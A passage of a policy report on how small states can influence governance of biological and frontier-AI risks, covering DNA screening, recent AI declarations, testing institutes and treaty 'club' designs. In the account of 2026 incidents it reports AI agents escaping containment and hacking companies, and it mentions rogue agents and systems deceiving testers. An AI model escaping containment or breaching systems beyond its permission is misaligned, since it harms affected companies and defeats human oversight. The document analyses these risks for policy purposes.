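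A promise to screen DNA orders is not always enough. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 had shipped them. AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere found in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs, but after an update it caught about 97% of those most likely to work as toxins.

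Screening suits small states better than most security measures because it is cheap. Two organisations in Switzerland, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, offer free screening software, so companies have little reason to object to the cost. A country with no DNA company can still require its universities to buy DNA only from companies that screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory throughout the EU, where 15 of the 27 members have fewer than 10 million people.

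An attacker needs only one DNA synthesis company that doesn't screen its orders. Benchtop machines that print DNA may eventually let a laboratory make its own instead of ordering it, which would bypass screening unless the manufacturers build screening into the machines.

### Ordinary outbreaks and extinction

The Pandemic Agreement is mainly useful against ordinary pandemics. Its vaccine-sharing system depends on working factories and shipping, and on the WHO having months to divide up the doses. Covid-19 killed perhaps 20 million people but left these conditions largely intact. A pathogen that could kill nearly everyone would probably stop people from coming to work long before a country of 5 million received its 1.22 million doses.

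CEPI's goal of a vaccine in 100 days is more relevant to extinction risk, since speed would help against a new pathogen of any origin. But 100 days might still be too slow for a pathogen designed to spread quickly or to defeat vaccines. Good surveillance helps against both natural and engineered pathogens, provided it looks for unknown pathogens as well as familiar ones.

DNA screening and the Biological Weapons Convention address extinction risk more directly, because an engineered pathogen is more likely than a natural one to cause extinction. Laboratory safety rules do too when they cover research that modifies dangerous viruses. None of these measures would have prevented Ebola outbreaks, and they have received far less diplomatic attention than vaccine sharing.

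Scientists want the sequences of dangerous pathogens to be public so that they can start on a vaccine at once, but an attacker could download them too. African countries want users to register so that companies can't avoid paying, and registration would also record which sequences each user had viewed. Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement requires its pathogen-sharing system to be consistent with rules on biosecurity and export control, so the system could include checks on users as well. So far the negotiators in Geneva have mostly argued about who gets the vaccines.

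## Calls, summits and testing bodies for frontier AI

Governments have signed several declarations on frontier AI since 2023, but none legally binds developers. Small states helped start two of the latest, a call by Norway and Finland in September 2026 and a summit in Barbados that November. Singapore has built enough technical expertise to influence how other countries test AI.

### The Norway-Finland call

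On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short appeal to governments and AI companies. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) reports that the idea came up about a week earlier, at a dinner in Rovaniemi, Finland, where European leaders had planned to discuss the Arctic. The two governments then spent a week calling other governments, whereas Vanuatu's core group had spent about six months on its climate resolution.

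They hurried because of what AI systems had done that summer. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave it internet access. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that Meta reported a similar case. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety executive, put the chance of this above 10%. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

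The text itself, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
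3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Testing before release would not have prevented the incidents that prompted the call, because they happened during testing. A model can do harm once a developer gives it tools, if the barrier between it and the internet is faulty. Independent evaluators would have to examine both the finished product and how the company runs its own experiments, and the call does not say whether "sufficient access" covers those experiments.

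Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both Finland's president and prime minister signing. Half of the countries have fewer than 10 million people: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore and Bahrain. The others were Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By late October nine more countries had joined, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Just before the Barbados summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the total at 32 states and the Commission.

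The call does not ask anyone to slow down. The 20 governments that signed it, which have almost no frontier developers between them, therefore asked for less than the heads of three companies that make the models. Stubb said the choice was to compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred to cooperate. Støre went slightly further and told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that development should go at a pace that keeps people in control. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports both remarks. The signatories may also have thought that asking for a slowdown would lose them support. The United Arab Emirates trains its own models, and many poorer countries worry more about being left without AI than about it becoming too powerful.

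Støre and Stubb held an online meeting in October to discuss what to do next. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, took part and afterwards suggested that interested countries test a system for reporting AI incidents. He compared it with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. A few governments could start a trial without waiting for the United States or China, which makes this the most practical proposal to come out of the call so far.

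### An atomic energy agency for AI

The institution in the third demand would set standards, with governments agreeing on which dangerous capabilities to test for and how. It would also let outsiders verify a developer's claims, such as how much computing it used or what its own tests found. Finally, it would call governments together when a model reached a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which the danger changes, such as being able to break into well-defended networks without human help.

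The call does not define the thresholds or say what governments should do once they meet. According to a Norwegian summary in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), the institution would summon states that cross the agreed limits. The official English text says only that states would be convened when a threshold is crossed.

Støre compares the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear power and checks that governments do not divert material to weapons. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it was founded in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspection work. The example is encouraging because it shows that an institution can come before the treaty that makes it important, but Eisenhower led one superpower and the other soon decided to take part.

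The IAEA's method of inspection would be hard to apply to AI. A government declares its plutonium and enriched uranium, and inspectors measure the material, seal it, install cameras and return to check whether any is missing. They treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. An AI model is a file that someone can copy onto a few disks, so counting copies would not work. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the computing power used for training. Inspectors could count chips, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is difficult to hide. But the same chips also run ordinary services, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

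A larger difference is who gets inspected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to the IAEA, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect all of Norway's AI work but only the Californian sites that the US government offered. To reduce the risk much, it would have to inspect mainly American and Chinese companies, and their governments would have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable technology. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seems to recognise this. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reports that he signed the call but also urged the United States and China to agree on their own pact, similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

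The IAEA's work on accidents may be a better model. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention under which a state must promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. Both superpowers signed on the first day, and it entered into force in October. Governments gave up very little by joining, and each could expect useful warnings in return. A rule on reporting AI accidents might appeal to them for the same reasons, though a runaway model would not release anything like fallout for other countries to detect.

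Støre has not said who should run the institution. He told the news agency NTB, in an interview carried by Digi.no, that the work might take place within the UN or more regionally, and that the G7 under French leadership was working on ideas. A G7 agreement would include the United States, but China and small countries are not members.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that countries exposed to the effects of AI should help to shape decisions about it instead of adapting to decisions made elsewhere. By his count, 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from close to 50 a year earlier and three in 2017.

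HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* says the organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, the heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. The United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state, and the UN's scientific panel on AI met alongside the summit (WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026)). Military AI was not on the agenda.

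The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to develop and use AI. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the call as a political appeal by the hosts without firm funding commitments, and says it is unclear which governments will endorse it.

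The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also asked UN members to write a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Gill says governments would use common terms, share lessons from accidents and near misses, and run tests with comparable results, without a treaty or uniform rules. For example, if institutes in Kenya and Singapore both measured how well a model could attack a computer network, each should be able to rely on the other's result. Guterres may not be able to see this through, because he leaves office at the end of December. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that he will advise his successor to give particular attention to the control of AI.

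Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that the countries of a region share a pool of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. If renting an H100 GPU costs $2.50 an hour, a pool of 1,000 would cost about $22 million a year, which a group of Caribbean governments and donors could probably afford. The pool would be large enough to test most openly available models and adapt them to local languages. It would be too small to build a competing frontier model, at about 1/1,700 of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in December 2025.

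Guterres has separately proposed a global fund to build countries' AI capacity, starting with about $3 billion in pledges, but Berliner Zeitung found that no donors had been named. At the same price, the whole $3 billion would rent only about 137,000 H100s for a year, or 8% of OpenAI's.

Giving poor countries more computing power might be worthwhile for many reasons, but it would do little to stop a frontier developer from losing control of a model. Helping them respond to emergencies is more relevant to that risk. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. If a rogue agent spread through badly defended networks, these teams would be among the first to notice it and shut down infected machines.

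Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made more specific demands than the summit's call did. She wants an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and she wants her government to buy AI only if it gets an off switch. A developer could easily refuse a customer as small as Barbados, but it would have more trouble refusing several dozen countries that insisted on the same terms.

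Berliner Zeitung found no commitment by the United States or China to the Bridgetown proposals. An American official told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI, and by the time of the Norway-Finland call President Trump had rejected the need for more regulation. China speaks more favourably of the UN and has proposed a world AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The two governments have also begun talks with each other on AI safety, which may matter more than anything agreed in Barbados but exclude other countries.

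### How Singapore uses expertise

A government that cannot test a model has to trust the company that made it or that company's home country. If it can run good tests of its own, other governments have a reason to invite it to meetings and may adopt its methods, since most of them lack the staff to develop their own. Costa Rica specialised in the same way on small arms, but AI testing requires computer scientists rather than diplomats.

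In 2022 Singapore, which has about 6 million people, released AI Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to test their own AI systems. In May 2024 it made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI Safety Institute. That month, leaders at a summit in Seoul agreed to form a network of such institutes. The UK government announced that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and keep track of AI incidents. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, Singapore was its only member with fewer than 10 million people.

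Members of the network have tested models together several times. In one exercise, which Singapore helped to lead, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English, and they were weakest when testers tried to get around them. In a later exercise on agents, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks.

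Work on languages is relevant to existential risk because anyone with a translation program can get around a safeguard that fails in Malay. A multilingual country also has an advantage over California in this work. In Bridgetown, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN panel, said that models performed much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

Singapore also brings together scientists from rival countries. In April 2025 about a hundred researchers met there, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading Chinese universities. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building systems that do what their developers intend, and controlling them once they are in use. It argues that competitors can share some of this research without losing much,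 just as rival airlines share information about accidents. For instance, an American company gains nothing if a Chinese one loses control of its model, so both should want better ways to detect when a system is deceiving its testers.

The Singapore Consensus does not commit anyone to fund or publish anything. Its value, if any, is in getting people who may later advise their governments to agree on the problems. American and Chinese researchers could both attend the conference that produced it because Singapore is on good terms with both countries. One of the organisers, the physicist Max Tegmark, has said that Singapore knows it will not build the most powerful AI and so wants the countries that will to talk to each other.

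Singapore shares some of what it learns with countries that have fewer specialists. In September 2024, it and Rwanda published the *AI Playbook for Small States*, a guide for the Forum of Small States that collects members' experience of using and governing AI with little money, data or staff. The guide is more useful to a ministry buying its first AI system than to one working on extinction risk, but a government needs some people who understand AI before it can negotiate about the worst risks.

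### What a testing body needs

Testers need access to models more than anything else. Anyone can download an open model and test it, as the network did in its first exercises. But the most capable models are usually closed, and the company that owns one decides who sees it before release, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. Testers need safeguards switched off because a model that refuses to help make a virus may still be able to. Britain has obtained such access through voluntary agreements, but it has much more to offer in return than most small states. Google DeepMind is in London, and Britain has one of the largest groups of government AI testers in the world, which can give companies useful advice.

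Testers are also expensive, because the companies they would check want to hire the same people. But an institute that specialises can begin with perhaps ten or twenty good researchers. Computing is a smaller problem. Renting eight H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each costs about $175,000, which is enough to run many open models. The biggest models need more chips, and long tests of agents can cost far more.

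Funding for existing institutes varies widely. Britain's has had about £66 million a year. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, and Singapore provided S$50 million to set up the research centre that became its institute. The American institute began with up to $10 million for 2024. For a country of 5 million people, $10 million a year would be about $2 per person.

By the test used earlier for countries acting alone, New Zealand could justify spending $10 million for its own benefit only if the spending produced about $15 billion a year in benefits for the world. Cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe by about one in 7,600 would be worth that much if the catastrophe destroyed one year's world output. A small institute might achieve this if it found a serious flaw that others had missed and the developer acted on it. An institute that repeated British tests on models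 already on sale would produce far less benefit.

Small states could avoid much of the cost by working with a larger institute. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, British and Norwegian ministers agreed on 12 November 2026 to explore closer cooperation between Britain's institute and AI Norway. This might include sharing methods for testing advanced AI and knowledge of its risks. The two countries discussed joint work even though Britain had not signed Norway's call at its launch. Nordic or Caribbean states could also share the cost of a joint institute, as they could with a pool of chips.

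No institute in the network can order a company to delay a model just because it failed a test. Unless a law gives them more power, the testers can only advise the company, warn their own government or publish their findings. A company that dislikes their conclusions may give them less access next time.

### What the agreements require

The UN has two permanent arrangements for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set them up in 2025, after talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. A timeline from the UN traces the mandate for its work on AI governance to the 2024 Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact agreed with it. The panel reviews evidence but does not tell governments what to do. UN members approved the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In June the panel warned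 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in September, on the day of the Norway-Finland call, it said existing safeguards were "unravelling".

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Berliner Zeitung reports that, according to Guterres, 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI. This seems to conflict with the Assembly's own debates on AI, but most countries had been left out of the earlier AI summits. Governments can use the dialogue to compare policies, but it cannot impose any.

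The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only text here that is legally binding on those that ratify it. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened it for signature in September 2024, including to countries outside Europe. It needs five ratifications to enter into force. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but can largely choose how. The convention does not apply to national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. A government could therefore comply fully even if a company on its territory trained a model that escaped human control during testing.

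French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that participants, including Finland and some of the largest AI companies, promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers behind the call. Two weeks later, Macron claimed the backing of 18 government leaders and 11 AI company leaders, and said that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain market access (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

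| | Who takes part | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish assessments; governments need not act on them |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing beyond taking part |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used |
| Norway-Finland call | 32 states and the European Commission | Nothing in law |
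| Paris Call | 17 or 18 states and 10 or 11 developers | Keep a political promise to test models and share warnings |
| Bridgetown Call | Hosts; other supporters not yet known | Nothing in law |

The Paris Call asks less of governments than the Norway-Finland call because it has no plan for an international institution. But it may do more to reduce the immediate risk, because its promises come from companies that have models to test.

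### Are the declarations empty?

Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, told Eriksen that Prime Minister Støre's initiative contained no treaty, obligations or sanctions, and amounted to a promise to make rules someday. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. He accepted that such appeals might help in the long run, but said the race was already under way.

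Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, thinks a global agreement would take years and distract from existing laws. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes him as saying that the EU and the United States could hold developers liable today under European legislation and the laws against computer hacking. He thinks prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the reckless behaviour. He may well be right, but his advice is for the EU and the United States. Denmark, as an EU member, can press the European Commission to enforce EU law, an option Barbados lacks.

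Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded on NRK that it was fair to ask what an appeal changes. He answered that when a few companies in a few countries control the research, everyone else has only diplomacy. This explains why Norway made the appeal but doesn't show that it is likely to succeed.

The earlier AI summits provide some evidence that it could. Quartz reported that the first one, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, produced a declaration, a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to convene a global panel of experts. The United States and China both signed the declaration. At Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish policies defining when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. Most did, some of them late. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety policies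 and report serious incidents. The voluntary promises gave legislators something to copy, and companies found it harder to call the rules unworkable when they already claimed to follow similar ones. But passing this law took a state with several of the leading developers inside its borders.

A declaration can also lead to a treaty without the great powers, as the 2007 one on cluster munitions did. The states that endorsed it in Oslo had agreed on what to ban, set a deadline of 2008 and knew where they would meet next. The Norway-Finland call has attracted 32 states, but they are much further from a treaty. They have promised only to "explore" an institution, with no date or draft, and have not agreed on what to forbid.

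Empty declarations also have drawbacks. Governments issued three texts on AI safety between 21 September and 23 November, each with its own supporters and follow-up meetings. A foreign ministry with one person working on technology can't keep up with all of them. And leaders who sign a declaration may feel they have dealt with the problem.

The signatories could answer the critics by starting the incident pilot that Wong suggested. Thirty-two governments can ask their own banks, hospitals and network operators to report when an AI system does something dangerous, and none of them needs American permission to share the reports. They would miss most accidents inside the laboratories, where a loss of control is likely to show first, unless the companies that joined the Paris Call keep their promise to share warnings. They could present their findings when the Global Dialogue meets again in New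 York in May 2027, or at the next AI summit, which Switzerland hosts in June.

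## Using market access and supply chains to bring larger powers in

Thirty-two governments have backed the Norway-Finland call, but a country or company that ignores it loses nothing. That could change if states formed what economists call a club, a group that benefits its members or penalizes outsiders to make joining worthwhile. One such club, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, now includes every country in the UN. Several plans would create a similar club for AI, using the members' markets and their place in the chip supply chain. Small states could join, but they hold little of the market or supply chain that would give the club its power.

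### The condition for joining

A government that considers only its own country's interests will join an agreement if

*C* < *P* + *B*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *P* is the penalty it avoids by joining and *B* is the benefit it gains. Most agreements on global public goods have no penalty, and a country gets most of the benefit whether or not it joins. *P* is then zero and *B* is small, so free riding pays.

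*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives four conditions for a successful club. The members must have something to share, each must gain more than it gives up, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders with little harm to themselves, and none of them should want to leave. An agreement that makes nuclear war less likely fails the third condition on its own, because countries that don't join also benefit from the lower risk. Its members would have to withhold something else from those countries, such as trade.

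William Nordhaus, an American economist, built a model to test whether tariffs could bring countries into a climate club. It divided the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Club members had to keep the price of emitting carbon dioxide above a set minimum, and they charged the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each version, a computer repeatedly picked groups of regions at random and let them change their membership if every region in the group gained, until no group could gain by changing.

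In Nordhaus's simulations, no region joined the climate coalition without a tariff. A coalition that began with the industrial countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, collapsed every time. But at a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2% or 3% was enough to bring in every region.

His example of the United States shows why. In it, the other rich countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4%. Joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year in climate policy. If it stayed out, the members' tariffs would cost it $15.6 billion. If it joined, it would gain $36.7 billion because it could charge tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Joining would therefore leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

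At $100 a ton the club mostly failed, because many regions preferred to pay the tariff. The cost of complying rises steeply with the carbon price, but the penalty stays the same. This is a bad sign for AI, since a country with leading AI companies would presumably find it much more expensive to stop developing better models than to test the ones it has.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he wanted governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation. He presented the model as an extended example and warned that tariffs on outsiders could damage the world trading system. In 2022 the G7 announced a "Climate Club" without such tariffs.

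### The ozone treaty

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists in California warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. Norway, Sweden and Finland were among the first to propose international controls. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to cut their use of CFCs, and later amendments phased the gases out.

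The treaty also limited trade with countries that had not joined. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from non-parties. By 1993 they had also stopped exporting CFCs to them and agreed to refuse their refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs. A non-party could avoid these limits by showing that it followed the same rules. The parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but dropped the idea because customs officers could not identify these goods. A coalition would have the same problem with products designed by a banned AI model.

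South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992, and the threat to its trade was probably a major reason. China and India also wanted money. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. It had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did by 1992. The trade limits had raised *P*, and the fund lowered *C*. Today 198 parties belong to the treaty and have almost completely stopped producing CFCs.

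An AI club would lack the advantages the Montreal Protocol had. Companies found substitutes for CFCs at a reasonable cost, and American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its own use even if few other countries did. The United States and the European Community, the largest users, were among the first members, so small states never had to threaten a great power's trade.

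### How many members before it starts

A penalty from one country is easy to ignore, so a club's first members bear the full burden of complying while the club is still too small to put pressure on anyone. Many treaties address this with a minimum-participation clause, under which no country has to comply until enough have ratified. The Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's CFC use in 1986.

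Imagine ten identical countries. Each one that complies spends $5 billion a year and reduces a shared risk by an amount worth $1 billion a year to each of the ten, so the world gains $10 billion for every $5 billion it spends. Each member imposes a trade penalty that costs each outsider $1 billion a year. Suppose for now that the penalties cost the members nothing and nobody retaliates.

| Members already in the club | Penalty avoided (*P*) | Benefit gained (*B*) | Cost of complying (*C*) | Net gain from joining |
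|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The first country to comply would lose 4, so none does, even though all ten would be 5 better off if they all joined. If the treaty instead takes effect only when six have ratified, a country loses nothing by ratifying early. Once six have ratified, each member is 1 better off than it would be with no treaty, and would lose by leaving. The other four each face a penalty of 6, so they join too.

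If the treaty started with only four members, each would give up 5 to gain 4 and would be better off leaving. If it needed all ten, any one of them could block it, as under a consensus rule. Real countries also differ in size, which can make one of them indispensable. The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until it was ratified by industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the others could not reach that figure without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

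### A club to prevent superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a plan from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes a much tougher club. The two organisations want to stop every country from building superintelligence, which is AI that is far better than people at every intellectual task. They do not assume that the United States or China will help at first.

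Middle powers would start the club, which would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The plan relies on a monitoring system like the one in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Under that system, inspectors would keep track of AI chips and how they were used.

The members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of outsiders' AI services. They would also agree in advance which kinds of AI research were too dangerous and how to respond to each. If a country continued such research, they would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut it off from their economies altogether. All members would act at the same time so that the country could not retaliate against just one of them.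 In the most extreme case, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves by force. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", but few governments are likely to agree that training an AI model counts as one.

The hope is that membership would become more attractive as the club grew. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, which would then be isolated.

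The 20% thresholds would be hard to meet. On recent IMF and UN figures, the 20 countries whose leaders signed the Norway-Finland call at its launch have about 15% of world output but only 6% of the world's people. Adding every other small state would not be enough, but India alone has nearly 18% of the world's people. Without India or China, even a coalition of the whole European Union, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh would fall just short on population. India could therefore demand major concessions for joining, as Russia did over Kyoto.

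The plan is meant as an alternative to what the same organisations call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker country allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins the race to superintelligence. In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, they argue that this works only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war with its rivals. Even then, the ally would have no protection if the patron later violated its sovereignty. The patron might promise beforehand to share power, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that it would no longer have an incentive to do so once it had won.

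Allying with the United States can benefit a small country before superintelligence is built. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes how the United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to obtain advanced American models, and calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But most small states have less to offer, and the Emirates would still be powerless against an American superintelligence.

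### Starting with the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would form an Executive Council with the power to change the rules. Other countries would join later, and a few with special influence over AI might get seats on the council.

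The draft would make it illegal to train a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers would need approval and monitoring to use between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not to use fewer. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times the upper limit. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Because training methods keep improving, the draft also bans research that would get around the limit. Governments would find existing AI chips, gather them in monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory.

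Under MIRI's proposal, a country that stayed out of the coalition could not buy AI chips, and members would refuse its AI services. MIRI also proposes rewards, such as access to the coalition's computers for approved uses and technical help for poorer members. It expects small countries to hesitate, because monitoring outsiders is expensive relative to their economies and they have few spies. If the large powers joined early and paid for most of the monitoring, small countries could join later at less cost.

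The draft treaty acknowledges a right to carry out limited cyber and military attacks, as a last resort, on facilities developing superintelligence (MIRI's *Summary* (2026)). A member could withdraw, but only after spending twelve months helping to make its chips and other dangerous assets harmless.

MIRI's approach is more likely to work if the treaty is ever signed, because a coalition that included both countries would control almost all the chips and could put real pressure on everyone else. But Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist, and small states could do little except argue for the treaty and prepare to join. The middle-power plan would give small states more to do from the start, but its penalties would fall on the two countries best able to withstand them.

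### Safety tests as the price of a market

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies test their models before release and accept independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their article, lists India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members as possible participants. Including the whole EU, they have about 29% of both the world's economic output and its population.

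These countries can probably use access to their markets to make a company accept testing, but they are unlikely to make it accept a halt. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, a quarter of it in these countries. Refusing their conditions would cost it $12.5 billion, so it would accept tests that cost $200 million. But suppose they also demanded that it hold back its best model everywhere for a year, and it expected to lose half its other customers to a competitor as a result. Complying with that demand would cost $18.75 billion, so the company would do better to leave.

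The true share is hard to establish. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took about half its revenue in the United States in 2024 and 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but most of its revenue came from advertising. Leicht suggests in *The Awareness Gap* that rules that slowed sales abroad could discourage investment in AI, though the American and Chinese markets might be enough to sustain progress.

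The European Union already sets conditions of this kind. Its AI Act requires developers to test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for the company in the example. Small EU members share leverage that none of them would have alone, though they also have to accept the EU's compromises.

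A company may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere if building one version of a product is cheaper than building two. This is called the Brussels effect. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks it is weakening for AI. He argues that it worked best when officials could settle technical rules without much attention. Politicians in the US now watch what foreigners demand of American technology companies, and a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask Washington to intervene. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) says that promises meant to avoid American tariffs and export controls, including promises to buy large numbers of American chips, will continue to shape EU policy on AI.

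LaForge and Orr's proposal would probably make released models safer, but it would need something like MIRI's inspections to cover models that a developer uses only for its own research.

### Who holds the supply chain

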